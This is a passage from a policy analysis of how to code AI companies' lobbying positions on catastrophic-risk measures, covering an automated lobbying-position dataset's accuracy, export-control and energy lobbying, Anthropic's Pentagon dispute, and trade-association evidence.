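Many lines contain no such hint. The team used a graph neural network for those, a program that learns from the links between items as well as from their features. The graph linked organisations to the bills they lobbied on, and the best version also linked lobbyists to the legislators they used to work for. It included each organisation's state and industry, and each bill's subject, sponsor's party and final status. The team trained the network on GPT-4's labels and on 22,635 positions collected by MapLight, a transparency nonprofit. If two organisations have usually lobbied alike and one has a known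 position on a bill, the network tends to assign the same position to the other.

The network did badly on "amend", so the team merged it with "monitor". They kept only predictions to which the network assigned a probability above 90 percent. The final dataset has 279,104 positions: 79,303 (28 percent) support, 11,162 (4 percent) oppose and 188,639 (68 percent) amend or monitor. The network predicted 196,683 of these, about 70 percent, from the organisation's connections rather than from anything the organisation wrote about the bill.

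Merging the categories loses information that is important to anyone interested in AI, because it groups a company that asks Congress to severely weaken an audit requirement with one that only reads the bill.

The AI companies' own reports would also mostly bypass the part of the pipeline that reads text. OpenAI's short list of subjects doesn't name a bill, so the first filter would drop it. Anthropic's entry for the AI National Security Safeguards Act has no word that suggests a position, so at best it would go to the network. A newer language model would interpret badly written lines better than GPT-4 did, but it couldn't find a position in a line that doesn't contain one.

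### What the accuracy figures measure

Two members of the team independently labelled a sample of lines, then tested GPT-4 on the 391 lines they had labelled the same way. GPT-4 chose the same label as they did on 96.9 percent of these. But people tend to agree on clear lines, so the test left out the lines GPT-4 was most likely to mislabel.

A large share of the text can be ambiguous. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of opinions in group deliberation, four graduate students marked 40 statements as oppose, neutral or support, and all four agreed on only 15. When the study's language model and one of the students were each compared with the other three, the model did at least as well as the student 94 percent of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have coded the unclear lobbying lines about as well as a person would, but a person wouldn't get 97 percent of them right either.

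The team also compared GPT-4's labels with MapLight's. Both had a position for the same organisation and bill in 1,182 cases, and they matched in 1,076 of them, or 91 percent. A high match rate is easy to reach because most recorded positions are supportive. Of the MapLight positions used to train the network, 80 percent were support, so if the 1,182 cases had a similar mix, labelling every line "support" would have matched about 80 percent of them. On the same assumption, about 233 of the cases were opposition, and up to 45 percent of those could be among the 106 mismatches. Some mismatches may not be errors, since organisations change their minds.

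The team reported an F1 score for the network in each category. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, so it is low if either one is low. For the "oppose" category, precision is the share of "oppose" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real opponents that the software finds.

The network scored 79 for support and 64 for opposition, out of 100. A score of 64 could mean that precision and recall are both 64 percent, or that nine in ten "oppose" labels are correct but the software finds only half of the opponents. The second case would be much worse for someone trying to find out who opposes a bill. The team tried 17 versions of the graph, and none scored higher than 64 on opposition.

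Predictions that pass the 90 percent cut-off should be more accurate than these scores indicate. The cut-off probably also removes a disproportionate number of opponents, because a network seldom predicts a rare category with that much confidence.

The team could test the network only on organisations whose positions were known, usually because they had disclosed them, but then applied it to organisations that had disclosed nothing. A company that opposes a popular safety bill has more reason to leave its position off the form than a company that supports it. If opponents are less likely to disclose, the network will be wrong about undisclosed positions more often than it was in the test, and nobody can measure the difference from the forms alone.

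### When similar companies disagree

Similar organisations often take similar sides. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, grouped Wisconsin's organisations by the positions they had registered, without using data on their industry. One cluster contained all the state's telecommunications companies, and another all five gun rights groups.

Frontier developers are an important exception. Anthropic backed the Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations, while OpenAI opposed it. The two companies sell similar products, lobby on many of the same bills and would probably share an industry code. If a network had data showing that OpenAI and Google opposed a bill but had no position for Anthropic, it would probably label Anthropic an opponent too. It could just as easily label a real opponent as a supporter. Both errors would make the industry look united, because the method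 assumes that companies in the same industry take the same positions.

AI bills cause two further difficulties. The training data end in 2022, so they include nothing from the disputes over frontier safety. The network also uses each bill's final status as an input, and bills still in committee don't have one.

### How missed opposition flatters an industry

Suppose 100 companies lobby on an audit bill. Forty support it, 40 oppose it and 20 want amendments or are only monitoring it. The invented results below give F1 scores of 80 for support and 63 for opposition, almost the same as the network's scores.

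| True position | Labelled support | Labelled oppose | Labelled amend or monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 34 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Oppose | 8 | 20 | 12 | 40 |
| Amend or monitor | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 23 | 32 | 100 |

The software identified only half of the bill's opponents. It coded twelve of the others as "amend or monitor", which hides their opposition, and eight as supporters. As a result, an evenly divided industry seems to favour the bill by about two to one.

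A hand check can correct the total number of opponents. If it shows that 20 of the software's 23 "oppose" labels are correct and that the software finds half of all opponents, the true number is 20 divided by 0.5, or 40. But the correction doesn't identify the 20 companies that the software missed, so it doesn't help a reader who wants to know a particular company's position.

### Labelled data for a test

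A fair test of the software needs positions that were recorded without it. The best-known ones for Congress are MapLight's, which its researchers took from organisations' websites, letters, news stories and hearing testimony. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020), in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org*, examined 130,707 of these positions from 2005 to 2018 and found that 74 percent supported a bill and 26 percent opposed one.

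MapLight's positions cover less than a fifth of the bills introduced in those years, and bills that advanced, had many cosponsors or came from the majority party were more likely to be included. MapLight also kept only an organisation's latest position on each bill number, which is risky when Congress replaces the text. The Affordable Care Act, for example, passed the House as a bill about home ownership for members of the armed forces. According to MapLight's *Bill Positions* page, the full collection has more than 225,000 positions from 2007 to 2021 and is no longer updated, so it doesn't cover recent AI bills. Researchers can license it for a fee.

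CHORUS is larger and covers the states. Hall and colleagues collected over 13 million positions from 17 legislatures, but about 10 million of them are testimony, much of it from private individuals. The about 3.5 million positions that lobbyists reported in eight states, including Colorado, Massachusetts and Wisconsin, are more useful for classifying company lobbying.

The support and oppose columns in the paper's summary table appear to be swapped. The table lists 22,212 supporting positions for Wisconsin lobbyists, but the paper's map of the state shows 34,179. It would be safer to recount the totals from the data before using them. In either order, opposition makes up at least 25 percent of the positions for or against a bill in each of the eight states.

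CHORUS also counts "support with amendments" as plain support in its numerical column, so Anthropic's first position on SB 1047, coded −1 above, would have scored +1.

Hawaii began requiring lobbyists to report positions in 2025. Gordner and Moore (2025), in *Bills, Backers, and Blocs*, counted 5,050 positions from the first session, of which 63 percent supported bills, 17 percent opposed them, and the rest were comments. Corporations, by contrast, opposed bills in 35 percent of cases and supported them in 29 percent.

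| Source | Opposition as a share of positions for or against |
|---|---|
| Automated federal dataset, 2009–2022 | 12% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, MapLight positions, 2005–2018 | 26% |
| Hall and colleagues, lobbyists in eight states | At least 25% in each state |
| Gordner and Moore, Hawaii, all organisations, 2025 | 21% |
| Gordner and Moore, Hawaii, corporations only, 2025 | 55% |

The automated dataset has at most about half the share of opposition found in the other sources. Part of the gap may be real. Lorenz and colleagues point out that groups defending the status quo often save their effort until a bill looks likely to pass, and most federal bills never get that far. But MapLight also covers Congress, and its share of opposition is twice as high. The most likely explanation is that filers who oppose a bill seldom say so on a form that has no field for positions. Among publicly traded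 companies in the automated dataset, opposition averaged 3.6 percent of positions in 2009 and 1.3 percent in 2021, while monitoring rose from 52 to 66 percent. Companies may have become less hostile to legislation, or more careful about what they put on the form.

### Machine coding of AI lobbying so far

Nobody appears to have published machine-coded positions on the AI bills of 2025 and 2026, and the closest projects code other things. In *AI Boom on K Street*, Moore (2026) reports Public Citizen's finding that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Moore adds that they overwhelmingly work for corporate interests seeking to influence federal policy or block state rules, but the count doesn't separate lobbyists pursuing one aim from those pursuing the other.

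Even sorting filings by topic is error-prone. When Hillier searched federal filings for preemption of state AI laws, nearly all the matches were irrelevant, because until mid-2025 most filings that mentioned preemption concerned financial institutions.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments that organisations and individuals sent to federal agencies about AI. They didn't code whether commenters were for or against a rule, but their checks are a good example for anyone coding positions. They reported precision and recall separately for each item, which showed that the software found only 65 percent of authors' affiliations. When a second model sorted the citations that simple rules couldn't place, the team kept only its high-confidence answers, about half, and coded the rest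 by hand. Of the 623 kept answers they checked, 620 were correct.

Comments like these also suit machine coding better than lobbying reports do. They run to several pages and often argue for or against something, so a language model has a position to find. But they cover agencies' rules and requests for information rather than bills, and companies can leave out what they say in meetings.

### Running the check

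The federal dataset is on the Harvard Dataverse, where a reader can find it by searching for "lobbying position", and its code is public. To extend the method to AI, a researcher could download the filings that name one bill, such as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Searching by bill number avoids most of the noise that Hillier ran into, though it misses filers who describe the bill without naming it.

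Two people should then code a random sample by hand, without seeing the software's labels. They should keep the lines they disagree about and publish how often they disagreed. They also need a category for lines that show no position, or they will guess too.

At the dataset's rate of 4 percent, a random sample of 391 lines would include only about 16 opposing ones, and missing half of them would lower the software's accuracy by only about two percentage points. The checkers should therefore draw a separate sample from each of the software's categories. The "amend or monitor" sample is the most important because that category is so large. If just 5 percent of its 188,639 positions were really opposition, the dataset would be missing more than 9,400 opposing positions, and adding them would raise its count of opposition by about 85 percent.

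To settle those cases, the checkers will have to look for letters, testimony and requested amendments, as they would for a single company, because rereading the same lines won't be enough. They will then have to report precision and recall for opposition separately.

The network step needs a different test. A reader could withhold some of the positions that lobbyists had to report in Wisconsin or Colorado, have the network predict them, and count the errors. The reader should also count errors separately for bills on which companies in the same industry disagreed, because those bills matter for frontier developers and an average over all bills would obscure them.

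Looking up the lobbying record for a state AI bill is often quicker than using software. Institute at Brown for Environment and Society's *New website allows users to track lobbying influence across 17 states* (2024) describes a public search page for CHORUS, but the data stop before the recent AI bills, so readers would need the states' own portals for those. Massachusetts is especially useful because its records include a position at each stage of a bill, according to the supplement to *CHORUS*. Those positions apply to whole bills, so they can't show where a company stands on Section 164 of S.3228.

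## Lobbying on export controls, energy and government contracts

AI companies lobby mostly on subjects other than safety bills. On the computer-industry page of Anthropic's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026, six of the 25 entries concern export controls. Five contain the words "export controls", and the sixth names the Chip Security Act. About half as many entries might concern catastrophic risk directly. Most of the rest cover military procurement, energy, jobs, health care and children's use of chatbots.

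Whether this lobbying counts as supporting or opposing catastrophic-risk measures depends on how strictly one applies the definition. Such measures are meant to keep AI from causing mass harm, and nobody drafts a bill on power-line permits for that purpose. On a strict reading, then, lobbying for the permits is neither support nor opposition. A reader who cares about results can fairly object that a chip ban might prevent more harm than a published safety plan, whatever its sponsors intended. A coder can often tell which side a company took, but informed people disagree about what to enter in the "effect" field of the coding sheet.

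### Why chip controls might reduce the risk, or not

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised processors, and a few American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the best ones. If the United States withholds them from China, Chinese developers have to train smaller models or train them later, which lengthens the American lead. A company that is a year ahead can spend three months testing a model, or hold it back entirely, without a Chinese rival overtaking it. Chips are also easier to count than software, so governments that knew where the chips were could more easily check compliance with an international agreement to limit AI.

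This argument's doubtful step is the assumption that developers with a lead will use it for safety. Anthropic's decision this autumn to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks shows that a leading developer will sometimes do so. But the leading American developers compete with one another, and a ban on chip sales to China does not slow that race and may speed it up by leaving more chips for American buyers.

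Critics also argue that the controls worsen the rivalry that makes everyone hurry. In *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the press release for the main chip bill of 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, says the country is "in an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party" and that the winner will determine the future of military superiority. He doesn't present the bill as a way to buy time for testing. When lawmakers moved in July to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

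Dario Amodei wants chip controls and has also called for coordination with China on the pace of AI. Critics could argue that the controls make coordination harder to get. He could answer that a hardware advantage gives a country something to bargain with. Both claims are hard to test until someone tries to negotiate.

Another objection to the controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry, leaving the United States without leverage. This is plausible in the long run, but China probably wants a domestic industry with or without American controls, since it has limited its own companies' purchases. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, China has both approved and throttled imports of the chips in dispute.

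Both camps also have money at stake. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that the restrictions cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would have fewer chips under the restrictions. It also trains partly on chips from Amazon and Google, and Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports a suspicion that this makes it more willing to annoy Nvidia. These interests belong in the motive column, where they roughly cancel out.

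### The GAIN AI Act

The first big fight was over the GAIN AI Act of 2025. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes it as requiring chipmakers to give American buyers priority over buyers in countries under an arms embargo, including China. The government would have had to refuse export licences for the most powerful chips whenever American customers were still waiting for them.

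The Senate passed the measure on October 9, 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so sponsors like to attach other measures to it.

Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, and Nvidia opposed it. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that the backers favoured a clause exempting "trusted entities" from licensing, which would have made their overseas operations easier. Amazon's cloud division privately told Senate staff that it supported the bill, according to Coinlive's *Amazon Joins Microsoft In Backing Legislation To Restrict Nvidia Chip Exports*. The same article calls Google and Meta neutral, but in a sentence about companies that had not taken a stance, so a coder should enter "none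 found" rather than 0 for each company until it declares itself neutral.

Each side described the bill as one would expect the other to. Nvidia, which opposed it, treated it as a product of worries about catastrophe and, according to Gizmodo, dismissed the thinking behind it as "doomer science fiction". The supporters mostly talked about competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, told Congress that the bill would keep American innovators "at the front of the line" for chips. Its president, Brad Carson, said that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use to speed up its own research.

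If Carson is right, GAIN would have helped American laboratories go faster, so it is odd to count backing the bill as support for safety unless one thinks an American lead makes the world safer. The bill would have changed who got chips first without reducing the number of chips in the world.

Nvidia argued that chips were not meaningfully scarce. But if American buyers weren't waiting for chips, the GAIN AI Act would have blocked few sales, and Nvidia would have had less reason to fight it so hard. Paperwork and uncertainty could explain part of Nvidia's opposition. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill covered even older processors that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions.

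In early December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Washington and argued against the bill to President Trump. Lawmakers then left it out of the final defence act. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that on the same visit Huang warned that state AI laws would harm innovation and national security. This warning needs its own row, separate from Nvidia's chip lobbying and coded as weak evidence of opposition, because some of those laws are catastrophic-risk measures.

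### The 2026 bills

Three successors came closer to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) summarises them, partly from Bloomberg's reporting.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese firms' remote use of such chips in data centres abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped overseas. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from foreign suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

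Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove the chip rules from the defence bill or soften them. In November, news broke that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. He testified that he did not believe she was an agent and that he never gave her sensitive information. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates said the news made the chip measures more likely to pass.

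Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman, signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3. His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the defense bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65 percent. None had become law as of December 4.

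Nvidia and Anthropic both disclosed lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act in the first quarter of 2026, but neither disclosed whether it supported or opposed the bill. Nvidia (2026) listed it under the trade code with the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, as "issues related to semiconductor trade policy and artificial intelligence". Anthropic wrote "matters related to export controls and model distillation".

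Other evidence has to show whether a company supported or opposed a measure. Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren on February 10, and she then announced plans for a bill with Banks to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Warren became a cosponsor when Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate in late April. These events are good evidence that Anthropic favoured a ban, but they are not a registered position on the bill's text.

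Nvidia's position on the Chip Security Act is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts the interview and notes that, according to Foster, the company put nothing in writing. Even if Foster remembers correctly, Nvidia could consider the tracking feasible without wanting it to be required.

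Nvidia may also have changed its position on the chip ban. At a hearing on December 3, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026), endorses no bill. In it, he sets out principles, including that the world's AI should run on American technology and that America should get the best chips first, and promises to comply with whatever the government decides. A promise to comply isn't support, so Nvidia should still be classified as opposed, based on the September evidence, until it endorses specific legislation.

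Banks's $5 million is roughly Nvidia's entire federal lobbying budget for 2025, which was $4.9 million, up from $640,000 in 2024. Nvidia spent some of that on other subjects.

| Bill | Anthropic | Nvidia | Others | Outcome by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | For | Against | Microsoft for; Amazon for, privately; Google and Meta none found | Left out of the defence act in December 2025 |
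| AI OVERWATCH Act | For, inferred from Amodei's meetings | Against in September 2026 | AMD against in September 2026 | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Lobbied, direction unknown | Lobbied, direction unclear | Semiconductor Industry Association against | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Lobbied, direction unknown | | | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |

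A coder shouldn't give all four bills the same sign. The Chip Security Act is the strongest candidate for a catastrophic-risk measure, because knowing where chips are helps enforce almost any later rule, including a treaty that slows everyone. Its stated purpose is to stop smuggling, though, so the "effect" field should read "adds a little". The AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act are contested because they deny China hardware, and whether that makes catastrophe less likely depends on how leads and races affect risk, which is disputed. GAIN is the weakest candidate because its advocates defended it as a way to help American companies, and a strict coder would record it as neither.

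### When the export is the company's own model

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 gave "export controls" a second meaning, restrictions on foreign access to AI models. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Commerce ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

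The order was therefore in force for 19 days, all in the second quarter, so the export-control heading in that quarter's report could refer to chips, the company's own models or both. The heading is the same as in the first quarter's report.

The surrounding entries point mostly to chips. They name the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation, and none mentions Fable, Mythos or the June order. But Commerce is new on the list of agencies, which points the other way. The Diffusion Rule doesn't settle the matter either, because it covered both chips and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models.

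Guesses about what a company is lobbying for can easily be wrong. On June 16, four days after the order, Monexus News (2026) inferred from a report of talks between Anthropic and US officials that the company wanted clarity on who may buy AI chips. The talks were almost certainly about Anthropic's own models.

The coder should split the heading into two rows, one for chips and one for the company's models. The evidence on each bill should determine the direction of the chip row. The models row should read "lobbied on the June order, request not public", with a note that Anthropic presumably wanted the order lifted.

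It is unclear whether asking for that would count as opposing a catastrophic-risk measure. The government's stated worry was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. This security concern overlaps with catastrophic risk if the models can help attack power grids or hospitals. But the letter restricted users by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to keep the models running for Americans, an American criminal would have had the same access as before. Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

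The fairest entry is probably "Opposed this order, supports a power to block", with the second half marked as a general statement. In its October draft, the company later outlined a process in which Commerce would have to persuade a judge.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. If the government keeps acting as though this is an export, the ambiguity could recur, because any frontier developer's "export controls" entry could be about its own products.

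### Energy and permitting

Data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, and companies want to build them sooner. OpenAI has sought White House support for Stargate, its plan for a vast network of data centres, and Altman appeared with Trump the day after the inauguration as the president moved to speed up siting, permits and funding. Anthropic's first-quarter report has a heading for "Supply Chain, Interconnection, Permitting" (interconnection means connecting a site to the grid). Nvidia devoted a full page to energy that quarter and stated there that no specific legislation was involved.

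Lobbying for faster data centre construction can be counted as opposition to safety because computing power is a main input to stronger models. If safety research and regulation are already behind, a law that gets data centres running two years earlier leaves less time to catch up. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI development could reasonably say that a company lobbying for faster construction is lobbying against them, even if it supports audits.

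Others think building data centres at home benefits safety as well as the country, because a future safety law could then apply to them. A developer that cannot get power in Ohio may build in the Gulf, where American inspectors have no authority and a foreign government could seize the machines.

The argument for ignoring energy lobbying is that many steps separate a permit from a catastrophe. The permit leads to a substation and then a data centre, which may be used mostly to answer customers' questions instead of training models. A developer turned down by one county will usually try another. Much of the dispute over data centres is about electricity bills and water, and a company's energy lobbyists may spend their time on who pays to upgrade the grid.

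Based on the current arguments, I think the accelerating effect is probably real, but nobody can say how large it is for a given bill.

 Nearly every developer also lobbies in the same direction on energy, so the subject does little to tell companies apart.

The default code for energy lobbying should therefore be "neither". A provision that adds or removes a safety condition gets its own row. If a bill offered fast permits only to data centres that protect their models from theft, a company that supported the condition would be supporting a catastrophic-risk measure, and one that asked to drop it would be opposing one. The coder should still list the energy lobbying so that a reader who thinks speed is the danger can count it.

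### Government contracts and the Pentagon dispute

Selling to the government and lobbying for those sales are ordinary business for a technology company, whether it sells AI or printers. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and that the next month the company offered its Claude products to all three branches of government for $1.

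Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to classify. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one.

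The dispute bears on catastrophic risk because weapons that choose their own targets are one way AI could kill many people, and because it tests whether a developer can keep a limit when its biggest potential customer objects. Anthropic also risked revenue, which is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement would be.

However, unlike a law, a contract term binds only one supplier. The military can buy from another that asks for no limits, and the restriction may then change very little except which company gets the contract. Mass surveillance is a serious harm, but it isn't mass death. Some people who worry about AI also think that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army uses its tools. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court's majority accepted a related argument, that Anthropic's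 ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

The reports combine requests that a coder should separate. In both quarters, Anthropic listed procurement, supply chain risk and "Acceptable Use Policy" under one heading. Requests to win a contract or to be removed from a list of barred suppliers should be coded "neither". Asking Congress to limit what the military may do with AI is a position on a measure, and the coder should record it on the sheet if the limit concerns weapons or anything else that could kill on a large scale. The company's own contract terms are conduct and go in a note.

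Anthropic appears to have done some lobbying of the second kind. Its first-quarter entry for the defence bill mentions provisions on the department's acceptable use policy, and its second-quarter report names the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. The right entry for these is "lobbied, direction unknown" until someone reads the bills and finds a letter stating Anthropic's position. Both titles sound like limits on military AI, but titles can mislead, as with Illinois's "safety" act, which was a liability shield.

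### Paying for government tests

Some companies want the government to have more money for testing models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does most of that testing, with developers' voluntary cooperation.

Funding for government testing can contribute to safety. An agency with no engineers cannot tell whether a company's safety report is accurate, and the power to block dangerous models is of little use to officials who can't recognise them. Charlie Bullock's point about federal rules also applies to this expertise, because a government cannot hire it in the months after a crisis.

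Supporting voluntary government testing can also be an inexpensive way for a company to avoid stricter rules. Taxpayers fund the testing, developers choose whether to take part, and a bad result doesn't require anyone to act. The company can then tell a senator that the government is already checking its models and a law would be redundant.

The coder can usually tell which of these is happening from what the company said about binding rules at the same time. If the company only asks for testing money, the coder enters +1 and writes "adds a little" in the effect field. If the company proposes the money in place of an audit requirement in a pending bill, the coder enters +1 for the funding and a negative mark for the audits, on separate rows. Combining the two scores would let a small appropriation cancel out the removal of a legal duty.

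The filings contain little evidence on this. Neither of Anthropic's two reports mentions the testing centre or its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The first-quarter budget entry names the Census Bureau, the Food and Drug Administration, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, so the omission is mild evidence that Anthropic wasn't lobbying for testing money that quarter. However, its heading on "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" could cover almost anything.

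A coder should be careful with entries that only look similar. The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up scientific research, so money for it is closer to a sales opportunity than to a safety test. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, lists the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would create safety standards, among the bills that align with Anthropic's interests. Legis1 infers this from what the company says it supports, so a coder shouldn't record it as Anthropic's position on the bill.

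### Three ways to handle a contested issue

A measure is contested when people who want to prevent catastrophe, and have no money at stake, disagree about whether it helps. Without the condition about money, a company could make any audit bill contested by paying for a study against it. Chip bans are contested under this definition, but a rule requiring developers to report the theft of a model is not.

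A coder can leave contested issues out, which keeps the result close to the definition and easy to explain. Anthropic's result then rests on safety bills, where it is mostly supportive with some large exceptions. For Nvidia, the only evidence left is Huang's remark about state laws. Readers may find it strange that the classification barely covers one of the most energetic lobbying campaigns in the field.

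Another option is to report a company's position without classifying it as supporting or opposing catastrophic-risk measures. Nvidia's entry would read "against chip restrictions (contested)" and Anthropic's "for chip restrictions (contested)", beside each company's record on safety bills. This keeps all the information but doesn't give a single answer to readers who want one.

The remaining option is to classify the lobbying under each assumption. The assumptions should be general views applied to every issue, not chosen bill by bill. One such view is that a longer American lead in AI makes catastrophe less likely. Another is that faster AI progress is the main danger, wherever it happens.

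| Measure | If an American lead helps | If speed is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Denying advanced chips to China | Reduces risk | Disputed: slower progress in China, sharper rivalry |
| Giving American buyers priority for chips | Reduces risk | Raises risk |
| Tracking chips abroad | Reduces risk | Reduces risk slightly |
| Faster permits for data centres | Reduces risk | Raises risk |
| Limits on military uses of AI | Disputed | Reduces risk |
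| Money for government testing | Reduces risk slightly | Reduces risk slightly |

Under the first view, Anthropic looks more supportive than before. Under the second, its backing for GAIN and its energy lobbying count against it, so it is classified as mixed. Nvidia is an opponent under the first view. Under the second, its campaign against GAIN counts as support for safety, although the company wanted to sell more chips and did not want to slow anything down. This result is awkward, but it follows from coding what a company asked for and recording its motive in another column.

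The best practice is to publish the contested positions without classifying them as support for or opposition to catastrophic-risk measures, and to add the two calculations whenever they would change a company's overall label. How much the label changes also depends on how much the company spent on each subject. Each calculation has to apply the same assumption to every company. A critic who discounts Anthropic's support for chip bans because the bans intensify a race cannot also count Nvidia's opposition to them against Nvidia.

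## Counting trade associations and super PACs

Nvidia's position on the Chip Security Act was hard to code partly because its trade association objected to tracking requirements that Nvidia's own staff had reportedly called feasible. A company can easily end up on both sides of a measure without being dishonest, because it may help fund an association whose position is a compromise among many members, or its president may donate to a super PAC that has other donors. The coder has to decide how much of these groups' activity to count in the company's record.

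### Associations and the state safety bills

The Future of Life Institute uses trade associations as evidence in its table of company positions. For Google's position on California's SB 53, it lists the opposition of TechNet, an association that represents Google. TechNet argued that the bill's scope was too broad and that its disclosure and reporting duties could expose trade secrets or magnify security weaknesses. Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, also opposed the bill. The institute writes that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups". These were Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

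| Association | Frontier developers it represents | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Google | Opposed | |
| Chamber of Progress | | Opposed | |
| CCIA | Google, Meta | | Opposed |
| Tech:NYC | Google, Meta | | Opposed |
| AI Alliance | Meta | | Opposed |

A blank cell means "not searched", and the lists of developers may be incomplete.

The institute describes the same kind of evidence differently for Meta and Google. CCIA and Tech:NYC represent both companies, but the institute's table lists Meta as opposing the RAISE Act, while for Google the institute writes only that an industry group "with ties to Google" opposed it. A reader who skims the two rows will think that Meta fought the act harder than Google did.

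TechNet's opposition to SB 53 likewise appears only in Google's row. A coder who attributes an association's position to one member has to attribute it to every member on the sheet. For TechNet, that means checking its September 2025 membership list for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's membership would matter most, because the company urged the legislature to pass the bill.

Trade associations' positions are useful evidence. Google was not on the SB 53 register under its own name, so its row would be empty without TechNet, and companies sometimes leave unpopular arguments to an association to avoid signing them. But an association's letter doesn't show which members wanted it. Google may have drafted TechNet's objections or been outvoted.

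### Members who only pay dues

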